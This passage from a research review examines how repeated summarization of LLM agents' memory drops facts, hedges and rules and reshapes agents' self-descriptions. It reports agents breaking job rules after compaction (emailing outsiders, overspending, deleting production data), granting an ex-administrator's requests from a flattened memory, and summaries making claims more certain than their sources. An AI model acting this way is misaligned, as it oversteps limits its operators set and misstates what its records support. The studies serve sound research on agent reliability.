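No single curve fits all these results, partly because they measure different things. When an agent hears a fact only once, each rewrite can only keep it or lose it, so its chance of surviving falls from the first round on. A store of lessons takes in new experience, so it can improve as long as the new lessons are worth more than what the rewriting destroys. Once the agent has seen most kinds of task, new experience adds less but every rewrite can still do harm, so the store would improve at first and then get worse.

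The damage could plausibly level off for facts that are easy to keep and for text that receives nothing new. The rules against cheating in Salle and colleagues' programming tasks disappeared quickly at first and then more slowly. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly revised scientific abstracts with no randomness in its choice of words, the text stopped changing after an average of 2.6 revisions. An agent's memory seldom settles like this because it takes in new history at every compaction.

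The claim that each round loses a steady amount has the least direct support. In Zahn and Chana's test, the share of decisions that didn't fully survive grew faster than the number of rounds, from 9% after one round to 38% after two and 54% after three. But compression rose at the same time, so we can't tell from these figures whether the extra rounds caused the loss. The number of rewrites does seem to matter when a model consolidates its experience a little at a time, but it is still unclear how much it matters for ordinary compaction at a fixed length.

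### Telling lost facts from false rules

A task score can fall because the memory has lost useful information or because it now contains errors. The remedies differ, since a larger memory might prevent the loss but make the errors worse.

An agent that has only lost its lessons should score about as well as it would without memory, so if it scores clearly lower, the remaining text is probably misleading it. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below its score without memory, which suggests false or misapplied lessons, but a difference of five puzzles in one run isn't conclusive.

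Removing text is a stronger test, since deletion can't restore a lost fact. Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised the success rate on WebShop by deleting one memory entry, a procedure that kept the agent clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. They also used an automatic method to improve the solver's prompt after ten passes of streaming, which raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt included an instruction to treat the lessons in memory as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the examples. That instruction shouldn't have helped nearly so much if missing information were the only problem.

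Neither test shows when the errors entered. To find out, researchers would have to check how many of the original facts each version of a memory still contains and how many of its claims the raw record supports. At each round, they would also need to compare the memory with a summary of the same length made in a single pass. In the invented example of the deleted branch, "I am careless" would fail both checks.

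## Which content disappears and which grows stronger?

Forgetting the color of a button does little harm, but an agent that forgets a ban on emailing customers, or that a diagnosis was only a guess, can do a lot. The three accounts also make different predictions about which content survives. Lack of space explains why something has to be dropped, but not what. If the summarizer's habits are the cause, it should favor the same kinds of content across texts. If poor instructions are the cause, summaries should omit whatever the prompt didn't ask for.

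### Striking details in short chains

People who retell stories keep some kinds of content better than others, a pattern that researchers call content bias. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* lists negative, social and stereotype-consistent information among the favored kinds. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether a language model has the same biases. They took the texts from five experiments with people and asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten each one, telling it that it could omit information. ChatGPT then summarized its own summary and summarized the result again, for three steps in total. The researchers ran five chains per experiment (with a slightly different procedure for the consumer reports) and counted how much of the original content remained.

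| Favored content | Example | Less favored content | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a gender stereotype | A wife cooks for a dinner party | She goes out for drinks with friends | 6 points |
| Negative | A traveler sits near a man with a nasty cold | She gets a seat in business class | 12 points |
| Social | A student has an affair with a professor | The student wakes up late and misses a lecture | 32 points |
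| Threatening | A shoe's strap can cause sprained ankles | The maker analyzes the way you run | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange | Chin hairs turn into spiders | Other details of two invented myths | 8 points |

The advantage is the difference in the percentage of original content that ChatGPT kept. It was largest for threats, but that experiment used consumer reports about a product that a friend wanted to buy. A sensible human editor would also keep the reports of sprained ankles and drop the sales talk, so part of this advantage may reflect good judgment. This explanation fits the traveler's story less well, because the sick neighbor matters no more there than the better seat.

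Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two mostly repeated it. The experiment therefore supports the second view's claim that a summarizer's habits decide what survives, but gives little support to its claim that small preferences build up over many rounds. Shortage of space can't explain why the affair outlasted the missed lecture. Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace the preference to the training data, since people have long passed on gossip, threats and stereotypes more readily, and the web is full of them.

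### A larger share of a smaller note

These figures measure how much of the original content survived, so they can't show that the striking details multiplied. ChatGPT lost those details more slowly than the rest of the content. Someone who reads only the summary may not notice the difference between striking details multiplying and other content disappearing faster.

Suppose an agent's notes on a week of running a website contain ten facts, two vivid (an outage and a furious customer) and eight plain. If a summarizer drops six of the plain facts, the vivid share rises from 20% to 50%, although the summarizer hasn't added or exaggerated anything. Even if it drops the outage too, the vivid share still rises to 33%, although only one of the two vivid facts is left.

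Small differences in survival rates can produce this effect over many rounds. For example, if a longer note has 20 vivid facts and 80 plain ones, and each round keeps 90% of the vivid facts and 80% of the plain ones, the ratio of vivid to plain facts grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 per round. After ten rounds, about 7 vivid and 9 plain facts remain, and the vivid share has risen from 20% to 45%. Although almost two thirds of the vivid facts are gone, the note would still make the period look unusually eventful to the agent.

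*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found a similar shift in summaries of Japanese YouTube videos. Compression removed many of the casual hedges (words such as "maybe" that weaken a claim). Formal hedges became relatively more prominent, but this increase was smaller than the loss of casual ones, so the researchers treat the change mainly as a removal of casual hedges.

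Acerbi and Stubbersfield did find one case where negative content grew in absolute terms. The traveler's story included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be a kindness or a theft. ChatGPT, like people, mostly resolved these negatively, adding thefts or other negative events that the original never reported. The negative version is no shorter than the ambiguous one, so pressure on space can't account for the change, and the second view explains it best. An agent could make the same kind of change when summarizing a log that says a colleague "took over" a task, which could mean that the colleague helped or interfered.

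Strong preferences could intensify in the same way. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustrative example, not a measurement, of how repeated summarization might strengthen a user's stated preference.

### Longer chains flatten emotion

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 chains of 100 retellings for each starting text. At each step, the model received only the previous message and a request to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A language model then rated the results.

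In one experiment, five social media posts announced the same career change with increasing emotion, from a flat statement to capital letters and tears. The two most intense posts lost 3.6 and 3.1 points of intensity on a seven-point scale, while the middle one lost 0.9. When all five posts were combined in one text, the most intense passage fell from 6.9 to 2.5. Emotion flattened in absolute terms, much as toxicity nearly disappeared in the chains of Perez and colleagues.

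The type of emotion still often survived. In a second experiment, each post expressed one of five emotions. After 100 retellings, the rating model picked the emotion that best described the text. Gemini then rewrote the text once more, this time for a human reader.

| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 retellings | After the rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
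| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Most final retellings of the disgusted post read as hopeful (61%) or anxious (33%). Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that emotions involving a moral judgment or an expectation are more fragile than basic ones. But the study used only one post per emotion, so the wording of particular posts could also explain the differences. The rating model had no "neutral" option, so a post rated angry may be only mildly angry.

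Hope grew in absolute terms. Its rating in the angry posts rose from almost zero to 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 5, and it rose about as much in the anxious posts. Gemini added encouragement that the original writers hadn't expressed. The single rewrite for a human then turned more than half of the anxious posts into hopeful ones, a larger share than after 100 retellings. So the instruction had a large effect, consistent with the third view, but the steady movement toward hope looks like a tendency of the model.

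Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that negative content is more likely to survive, while Ghafouri and Ferrara found that strong emotion fades. Both can be true, because the first study counted which events survived and the second rated the tone. For example, a summary can still mention an outage after dropping the alarmed language used to describe it. The models used in the two studies are also about three years apart, and nobody has made both measurements on the same chains.

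Training may explain some of the flattening. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that summaries become emotionally flatter as a model goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach it what a good answer looks like. Neutral statements replace phrases such as "deeply concerning", even as factual accuracy improves. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) reports the same shift and suggests that it may come from a penalty used in that training to keep a model close to its earlier version. If training is the cause, the second view is right that the pull comes from the model, but its direction could change with each new generation of models.

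### What was left of a news story

Ghafouri and Ferrara also followed 26 details of an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. After 100 retellings, an average of 8.8 details remained, and most of the losses came in the first 20. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50, so it ended up slightly denser, with one tracked detail for every six words instead of every seven or eight.

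The name of the city survived in every chain. Sums of money and quantities also lasted well, but only 35% of the dates and 30% of the vote counts remained at the end. Percentages, quotations, hedges and the speakers' claims fared even worse, with half of them gone within one to three retellings. The final summaries kept roughly who did what, where and for how much, but not the evidence a reader would need to judge it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns that repeated summarizing leaves an agent with a sanitized, generic history that fails in unusual cases.

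The prompt set no length limit, so lack of space didn't force any of this. The model's habits and the prompt's request for the important parts could both have led Gemini to write 50 words.

Whether a detail survives also depends on what surrounds it. In another experiment, Gemini retold arguments about zoning and about a controversial campus speaker. When a text contained four arguments, the two that the researchers expected people to find stronger kept 25% of their key ideas, and the other two kept 14%. This difference almost disappeared when Gemini retold each argument separately. The environmental case for apartment buildings kept 34% of its key ideas when retold alone and 14% when retold with the other three arguments.

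Disagreement was especially likely to disappear. A text about data privacy set out three viewpoints, and on average fewer than one of them survived. Only 59% of the final versions still acknowledged a trade-off, which all the originals did. Gemini also added structure. The original had no numbered or bulleted lists, but the final versions averaged 1.1. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" rose from 3.4 to 5.9 per 100 words, but that rate can rise in a shrinking text even if the number of such words doesn't. An agent whose notes changed in the same way might remember that a decision involves cost and security, but forget that the security team objected to it.

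Some details disappear only because of their position in the summary. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one line about a user's favorite skincare brand through a growing summary. In session 8, the line was at word 136 of 340. By session 30, it was at word 1,164 of 1,255. The summaries then began to exceed their word limit, so the software cut off the end, and the line was gone by session 35. The limit made some loss necessary, but cutting from the end was a design choice that a developer could easily change.

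### How people judged the retold texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either an original text or a version that had been through the 100 retellings and the final rewrite, with about 200 participants for each type of content. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. Most readers of the retold version still knew the cost of the project and the level of public support, but almost none could name the councilman who opposed it. They noticed that something was missing and rated the article less informative.

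Two other texts, about artificial sweeteners, became more credible when retold. On a seven-point scale, the heavily hedged one rose from 3.8 to 4.4 and the very assertive one from 3.4 to 4.3. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that retelling makes text seem more authoritative while its substance declines. That goes a little beyond the data, since they measured recall on one article and credibility on different texts. The researchers had also written the sweetener texts to sound unusually tentative or certain, so more ordinary wording was bound to seem more sensible.

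Retelling improved some impressions but worsened others. Ratings of how fairly the text about the campus speaker presented both sides fell from 6.5 to 4.5, and the emotional posts seemed less genuine. A developer who checks an agent's memory by reading it might therefore notice a missing viewpoint, but can't conclude that the facts are intact because the wording sounds sensible.

### Rules that drop out of the summary

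A rule that applies to the whole job is easy to lose, because it is old by the time the agent compacts its context and usually has little to do with the current step. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how losing such a rule affects an agent's behavior. Each of its nine tasks starts with a rule in the conversation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the agent receives a request that it can fulfill only by breaking the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checks the action itself, for example the recipient's address, to decide whether the agent broke the rule.

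Chen tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each task three times per model and condition. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.5. When the rule was never given, the models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time.

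DeepSeek failed more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs, or 59%) than when nobody had stated a rule (10 of 27, or 37%). Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request look normal while omitting the reason to refuse it. But chance could easily produce this difference.

The violations depended on whether the rule was still in the summary. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where a model judged that it had survived, and in 38% of the 315 runs where the model judged that it hadn't. Those counts include some runs with deliberate interference, but the rates were almost the same (0% and 40%) when three other judges voted on 81 compaction runs.

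A direct test by Chen supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also followed the rule when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the history wasn't the problem.

### Which model writes the summary

GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction in the main test, which could mean that it was a careful agent or a careful summarizer. To find out which, Chen had three models act on one another's summaries, with 15 runs per combination. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke a rule.

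| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came mostly from its own summaries. When it acted on a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rule in about half the runs. On average, changing the summarizer affected the violation rate more than changing the acting model, but both mattered. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 93% when DeepSeek acted to 33% when Claude did, so Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent is slightly too strong.

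This is good evidence for the third view, because GLM kept rules that other models dropped from the same kind of history. Space still matters when the limit is very tight. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A rule in these tests is about 47 tokens, or very roughly 35 words, so a 15-word summary usually can't hold all of it. A 300-word summary has plenty of room, so the 12% of rules missing there were lost because the model chose poorly what to keep.

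The violation rate also depended on the compaction method. It reached 38% with a method that kept only recent messages, but stayed at 0% with one that always kept the oldest message, which contained the rule. Repeated compaction raised the rate further, to 78% after four rounds.

### Why safety norms seemed to survive

Five of Chen's rules were ordinary company policies, and the other four were safety norms that models learn in training. Compaction raised violations of the company policies by 50 points on average, but violations of the safety norms by only 6.

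| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 points |
| Don't email outside the company | 62 points |
| Don't send status reports by email | 43 points |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 points |
| Work only in one server region | 33 points |
| Don't delete production data | 14 points |
| Don't read secret keys | 10 points |
| Don't disclose a customer's Social Security number | 0 points |
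| Don't turn off audit logging | 0 points |

These figures measure behavior, so they don't show that the safety norms survived in the summaries. The summarizers may have dropped both kinds of rule equally often. A model that has lost the note about Social Security numbers can still refuse because it was trained to, but it wasn't trained to enforce a $100 limit. A developer who tests compaction only with obvious safety violations could therefore wrongly conclude that compaction is harmless.

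The effect also depended on where the rule was stored. Compaction didn't increase violations when a company policy was in the system prompt, which the tested setup didn't compact. It increased them by 50 points when the policy came from a user's message and by 45 when it came from a stored memory. Re-inserting the rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero. So the loss is avoidable, but only if someone knows in advance which sentences are rules.

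### Claims that become more certain

A summarizer can strengthen a claim by deleting a qualification. Leaving an outage out of a note only reduces the number of claims the note makes. But shortening "the update may have caused the outage" to "the update caused the outage" makes the claim stronger than the original, even though the summarizer added nothing.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini compared the certainty of each sentence before and after. When checked against 129 people, its judgments were closer to the group's consensus than a typical person's were. Between 30% and 49% of the rewrites changed the certainty, depending on the model, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One rewrite of a radiology report changed a lung disease from a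 possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone to a definite one.

The models then paraphrased their own output up to five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With radiology reports, the changes kept accumulating, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% to 40%. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, so later rounds had more left to remove. This may explain the difference, but this explanation wasn't tested.

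Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated retelling made some versions of a text more assertive and others less. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with scores from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 retellings, all of them scored close to 4.4. If a model moves texts toward one level of assertiveness like this, careful scientific and medical writing will often start below that level and come to sound more certain.

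The second view would predict this drift toward a preferred level. But all ten texts concerned sweeteners, so 4.4 may be the confidence Gemini tends to express on that topic. Belem and colleagues tested the related idea that models make a claim firmer when they agree with it, and found no meaningful link between a model's belief and the change in certainty. A stylistic habit seems more likely, especially since the models changed certainty more often when they had to write like a newspaper.

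Telling the models to keep the original certainty, meaning and facts helped only partly. Increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed it. Removing the randomness made the distortion worse, mostly by raising certainty further. Mohamed and colleagues found the opposite for facts in repeated translation, but the result fits Griffiths and Kalish's account of learners who always pick the most likely option.

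### Plans that become events

Agents' memories can change in the same way. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) had models extract memories from long conversations and then consolidate them repeatedly. They tracked errors in the timing of events and in their certainty (whether they were planned, uncertain or done).

| Model | Timing errors at extraction | Timing errors in round four | Certainty errors at extraction | Certainty errors in round four |
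|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8% | 70% | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen | 7% | 91% | 12% | 93% |

These are some of the steepest increases in any study of repeated rewriting, but Liu and Zhao warn against attributing them to repetition, because the set of records, the writer's settings and the number of passages each record cited also changed from round to round. If each statement has a 10% chance of containing an error, about 65% of records that combine ten statements will contain at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The error rate per record could therefore rise steeply as records combine more statements, even if no single statement became less reliable.

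This kind of mistake can also happen in a single write. In one conversation, a woman named Sharon Brown hopes to start a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her friends and contacts as supportive. The stored memory combines these into a more complete story, in which she is actively building the academy with their support. The conversation didn't establish that she had begun building it or that their support was for this project.

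In another case, a man named Tim is learning the violin and has played the piano for four months, but in the memory, he has been learning the violin for four months. Every part of such a memory can come from the conversation even though the combination is false. Liu and Zhao examined 400 unedited memories, and about a fifth still lacked full support after a search through the earlier conversation.

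A shortage of space doesn't explain the change to the academy well, since "hopes to build" is barely longer than "is building". The experiment can't distinguish between the other two explanations. The models may tend to turn loose facts into a tidy account, or the instruction to consolidate may have encouraged them to connect unrelated facts.

### What agents do with a flat statement

Qualifications lost from memory change what an agent does next. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which turn conversations into stored facts. In one test, an early remark indicated that a user named Alice was an administrator. She later lost that status in a session the agent never saw. Both products stored a flat statement that she had been promoted, with nothing to show that it might be out of date. An agent relying on this memory granted 69% of her requests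 with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, although she was no longer entitled to any of them. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none.

Each condition had only 16 requests, and no summarizer could have known about a change in a session it never saw. But a summarizer could have kept the original wording, and Kwon shows that wording matters. When the memory said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, two Claude models granted none of the improper requests, and three other models granted 24 to 40% of them. When the memory stated this as fact, all five granted 81%. Naming a source for the claim made much less difference.

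In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon tested whether the format of a note can help a qualification survive compression. Each of 60 claims appeared in two versions, one with the qualification in parentheses and the other with it on a separate labeled line, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". The same model compressed both versions alongside the same filler notes and under the same tight limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 30% of cases with the label and 14% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% with the label and 41% without it.

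Padding the parentheses with extra words didn't help, so the benefit came from making the doubt explicit rather than giving it more space. This favors the third view, since changing the format saved information that the same summarizer otherwise lost within the same limit. The labels still failed in many cases, and they helped least with notes that had to record disagreement between sources. With Sonnet, the benefit for those notes was close to zero.

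## Does the drift reach an agent's description of itself?

A summarizer that turns "probably an administrator" into a flat fact changes what an agent believes about a user. The same kind of edit to a note about the agent could change how the agent describes itself, and perhaps how it behaves. For that to happen, four things have to follow one another. In the invented example of the deleted branch, they are:

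1. The agent records the event: it deleted a branch after an ambiguous instruction, and the user restored it.
2. Rewriting changes the record until it reads "I am careless".
3. That sentence enters the agent's self-description, for instance a profile that loads at the start of every session.
4. The agent acts differently because of it. It might ask permission for every small deletion, or refuse to clean up branches at all.

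The argument can fail at any of these points. The agent might never open the old file containing "I am careless", or it might read the file regularly without changing how it works. Researchers have studied parts of this chain separately, but nobody seems to have followed one event all the way through it.

### Recording and rewriting what the agent did

Agents do record their own actions. Claude Code's notes include mistakes to avoid. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, software for running always-on agents, gives each agent a folder with one file for memories and another, called SOUL.md, for its character. The memory file could record the deletion as an event, and the character file could list carelessness as a trait.

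There is also good evidence that rewriting damages records, but almost none of it concerns agents' descriptions of themselves. The small model that Colaco and Lahjouji tested lost about half of its twelve facts when it kept only summaries, and other models recorded plans as things that had already happened. A model would probably treat a note like "I once deleted a branch" in much the same way. But notes about the model itself could be different, because training shapes how models talk about themselves far more than how they talk about a subject like pharmacology.

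To find out, researchers would need to hold the events fixed and vary only the number of times a model summarizes notes about itself. No published experiment appears to do this. The claim that repeated summarization distorts self-descriptions is therefore an inference from its effects on facts, rules and plans.

*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) has the closest design. It tests MemDream, a memory system that stores conversations as a network of about 300 linked items and periodically consolidates them. The researchers ran between 1 and 20 rounds of consolidation on the same conversations. Over 20 rounds, the retention of rare facts and the quality of answers each fell by about 12 to 13%. The rate of invented content in newly written items was 27% at the start and 25% at the end, so extra rounds didn't increase it.

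The decline is mild, and MemDream's design probably helps, since faded memories can come back and the system favors items that have helped answer questions. The result doesn't transfer easily to self-description, though. One of the checks measures whether the names in memory occur in the source, so it would miss a change from "once deleted a branch" to "careless", because neither phrase contains a name.

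An experiment on self-description could start from a fixed log in which an agent does some things well and others badly. Some copies of the agent would summarize the log once and others two, five or ten times, always to the same final length. Each copy would then write a profile of itself, which the researchers would compare with the log. Repeating this with a log about a different agent would show whether models rewrite notes about themselves differently from notes about others.

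### Agents that edit their own profiles

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their self-descriptions. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent died if its water ran out. Each agent played a character, ranging from a medic who won't refuse aid to the dying to a poisoner whose one stated limit is that she won't kill a child. A profile listed the character's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Each agent had a fixed copy of its profile and a copy it could edit.

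The agents wrote their own memories and scored each one for importance from 1 to 10. When the scores of new memories reached a set total, the model received both profiles and a selection of important memories, and decided whether to revise the editable profile.

The main pilot had nine runs of up to 300 time steps, with three levels of water cost. In these runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 (24%) concerned self-deception, more than any other subject. A cult leader named Drusa added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

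So agents do write new claims about themselves after reviewing their memories. These additions made the profiles longer, so a shortage of space can't explain them. The model's habits and the instructions are both plausible causes. Nothing in the prompt mentions self-deception, but the agent has to compare two versions of itself and decide whether it has changed, which makes a story about moral growth more likely. Ng and colleagues didn't run a condition without personas, so they can't separate the influence of the characters from Claude's trained tendencies. The starting profiles may also have contributed, since Seraveth's original values already included trusting no one fully, "least of all myself".

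The researchers sorted the boundaries by subject after seeing them, and nobody has repeated the sorting independently. The 24% is therefore a rough figure.

A second study varied the threshold, with one run of 40 time steps at each setting.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Total revisions | Average time of first revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 5 | Step 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 2 | Step 27.0 |
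| 150 | 1 of 25 | 1 | Step 35.0 |

Lower thresholds led to earlier and more frequent revisions, as expected when agents have more chances to revise. But each of these eight agents revised its profile exactly once, so the threshold study includes no case of an agent rewriting a self-description it had already rewritten.

The pilot does contain one long sequence of revisions. Hale, a water trader whose profile called him "constitutionally allergic to charity", revised that profile five times in a single run and ended up describing himself as "capable of self-deception". He died before he could reflect in six of his nine runs, so he was unusually lucky to survive long enough for five revisions. He could also see his original profile each time, whereas an agent that summarizes its own summary usually sees only the latest version. Seeing the original might keep a description stable, or it might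 encourage change by inviting a comparison.

The researchers also found little sign of a drift toward kindness, which the second view might predict for a model trained to be helpful and harmless. In one pilot run with the lowest water cost, the seven ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and classified the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protect other people was one. In the threshold study, that gain was two at each of the lower thresholds and zero at the highest.

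None of this shows that the agents' behavior changed. The simulation doesn't enforce an agent's stated boundaries, so an agent can promise to stop rationalizing inaction and still not act. The researchers didn't test whether agents behaved differently after writing new boundaries.

### Which traits models infer from events

Before "I am careless" can appear in a profile, a model has to infer a trait from something that happened. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of inference in *Do AI Personas Grow?* and built a benchmark for it called BFI-Adapt. Eleven language models each played 100 invented people. In character, the model answered a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, read about a major life event such as a promotion or a divorce, wrote a first-person reflection on it, and answered the questionnaire again.

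The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Earlier research gives a typical direction of change in people for 27 combinations of event and trait. The simulated personas mostly moved in that direction for 14 of them and in the opposite direction for the other 13.

Retirement produced the clearest error. People tend to become less conscientious after retiring, but every model tended to make its retirees more conscientious. In the median model, only 11.5% of the personas that changed became less conscientious.

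The results also show a consistent bias. After each of the 11 events, conscientiousness rose in more personas than it fell, and openness fell in more than it rose. Agreeableness rose more often than it fell after nine of the events. Whatever the event, the models seem to describe a person who becomes more responsible and considerate but less curious, as the second view would predict. If a model interprets its own history in the same way, it may be more likely to write "I have become more careful" than "I am careless" about the deleted branch, although one restored branch supports neither statement.

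Some of the apparent errors are less serious than they look. Wang and colleagues estimate that the average change in people is only about 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is the low end of their benchmark for people, only 53 to 61% of people would change in the expected direction. A model that changes about half of the individual personas in the expected direction could therefore be fairly realistic. The reversal for retirement is too large to explain this way.

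The personas also responded too uniformly. The standard deviation of their changes was typically 0.19 points, well below the human benchmark. Uniform changes don't necessarily make personas more alike, because if everyone's conscientiousness rises by 0.2 points, the differences between them stay the same. To show an attractor, researchers would need to find that personas with different starting scores moved closer together.

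In a follow-up with eight models, the researchers also had the personas make choices in concrete situations before and after the events. Changes in questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with changes in these choices (0.003 to 0.105, where 1 would be a perfect match). So a model that describes its persona as more conscientious doesn't necessarily make more conscientious choices.

The study used simulated people, not agents describing their own work, and each persona reflected once on a single event. It is therefore evidence of which way a model might shift a self-description, but not of whether repeated rewriting would shift it further.

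### How far a description has moved

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, measured changes in self-description as a distance. They converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The distance between two embeddings a and b is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

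An agent running on GPT-4o mini received a starting profile and then went through a series of simulated exchanges. In one experiment, its description of itself stayed close to the starting profile at first, then moved sharply away around turn 11 and remained there. Some parts of the profile changed more than others. By turn 6, the agent's role, version and confidence threshold had changed considerably, while its main directive and catchphrase had stayed about the same.

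This measure can show whether and when a description has changed, but not in which direction. If the embeddings were arrows on a page, one agent's description might turn 30 degrees to the left and another's 30 degrees to the right, perhaps because the first agent now calls itself careless and the second meticulous. Both descriptions would get the same score, because each is 0.13 from the starting point, although the distance between them is 0.5.

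Embedding distance also doesn't measure whether the new description is true. Adding a correct paragraph about a new project could move the embedding further than replacing "careful" with "careless". Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that such distances can miss contradictions.

The paper also defines a persistence score, which can miss slow drift. The score divides the average distance between consecutive descriptions by the largest distance between any two descriptions, then subtracts the result from 1. If an agent's description moves in one direction in ten equal steps, each step covers a tenth of the largest distance, so the score is 0.9 out of 1. An agent that became slightly more self-critical with every rewrite would look stable by this measure, however far its description had moved overall.

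How well the agent retained its description of itself was only weakly connected to its performance. It failed a strict test of stating its assigned name and role in all five experiments, yet it often planned well when it had suitable tools. In another experiment, it got a perfect persistence score both with and without a memory system that retrieved earlier text, but it planned better without the system. The experiments used a small model and few trials, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

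Other definitions of identity can miss a changed self-description. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) proves that an agent's identity stays the same through any number of consolidations, but it defines identity as a hash, a short code computed from selected data. That data doesn't include the memory that consolidation writes, so the hash would stay the same even if consolidation wrote "I am careless". The hash can still reveal whether someone has tampered with the data it covers.

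### From self-description to conduct

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether changing an agent's self-description changes how it responds, and whether changing it back undoes the effect. The original description told an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. The edited one told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. In two of the four conditions, the agent also had memories from repeated interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence. The agent then responded to five difficult situations, such as a suspicious payment and a security update with incomplete information.

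GPT-4.1 scored the responses. In the table, "decisiveness" measures how strongly a response showed the style of the edited description, and "match" measures how well it fitted the description the agent had at the time.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisiveness | Thoroughness | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
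| Original restored | Kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Behavior didn't return to baseline after Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory. Decisiveness stayed at 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

By the same calculation, 94% of the loss in thoroughness remained. Deleting "I am careless" from a profile might similarly help little if the agent has already written many other notes influenced by that statement.

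However, the agent may just have been giving users what they had asked for, since its memories recorded that they wanted quick, confident answers. This explanation is simpler because it requires only an ordinary use of memory, not a lasting change in how the agent saw itself. To tell the two explanations apart, Tallam would have needed a comparison agent that had the same interactions but kept the original description throughout.

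The edited description had a large effect even without memory, raising decisiveness from 2.0 to 7.0. This is the most direct evidence that a self-description can shape responses. But the description was practically an instruction to be decisive. The effect of a description like "I am careless" is harder to predict because it doesn't tell a model what to do. The model might act carelessly and make more mistakes, or it might take the sentence as a warning and check its work more carefully.

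Tallam then ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using automatic measures of how much each response differed from the control's. By the measure based on meaning, responses after the restoration still differed from the control's almost 80% as much as those with the edited description and memory did. But the memory in this pilot was the same 50 general technical questions and answers whatever the self-description had been. So the restored agent's input seems to have contained nothing from the edit, and the remaining difference probably came from the extra text. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish a lasting effect of the edit from a general sensitivity to context.

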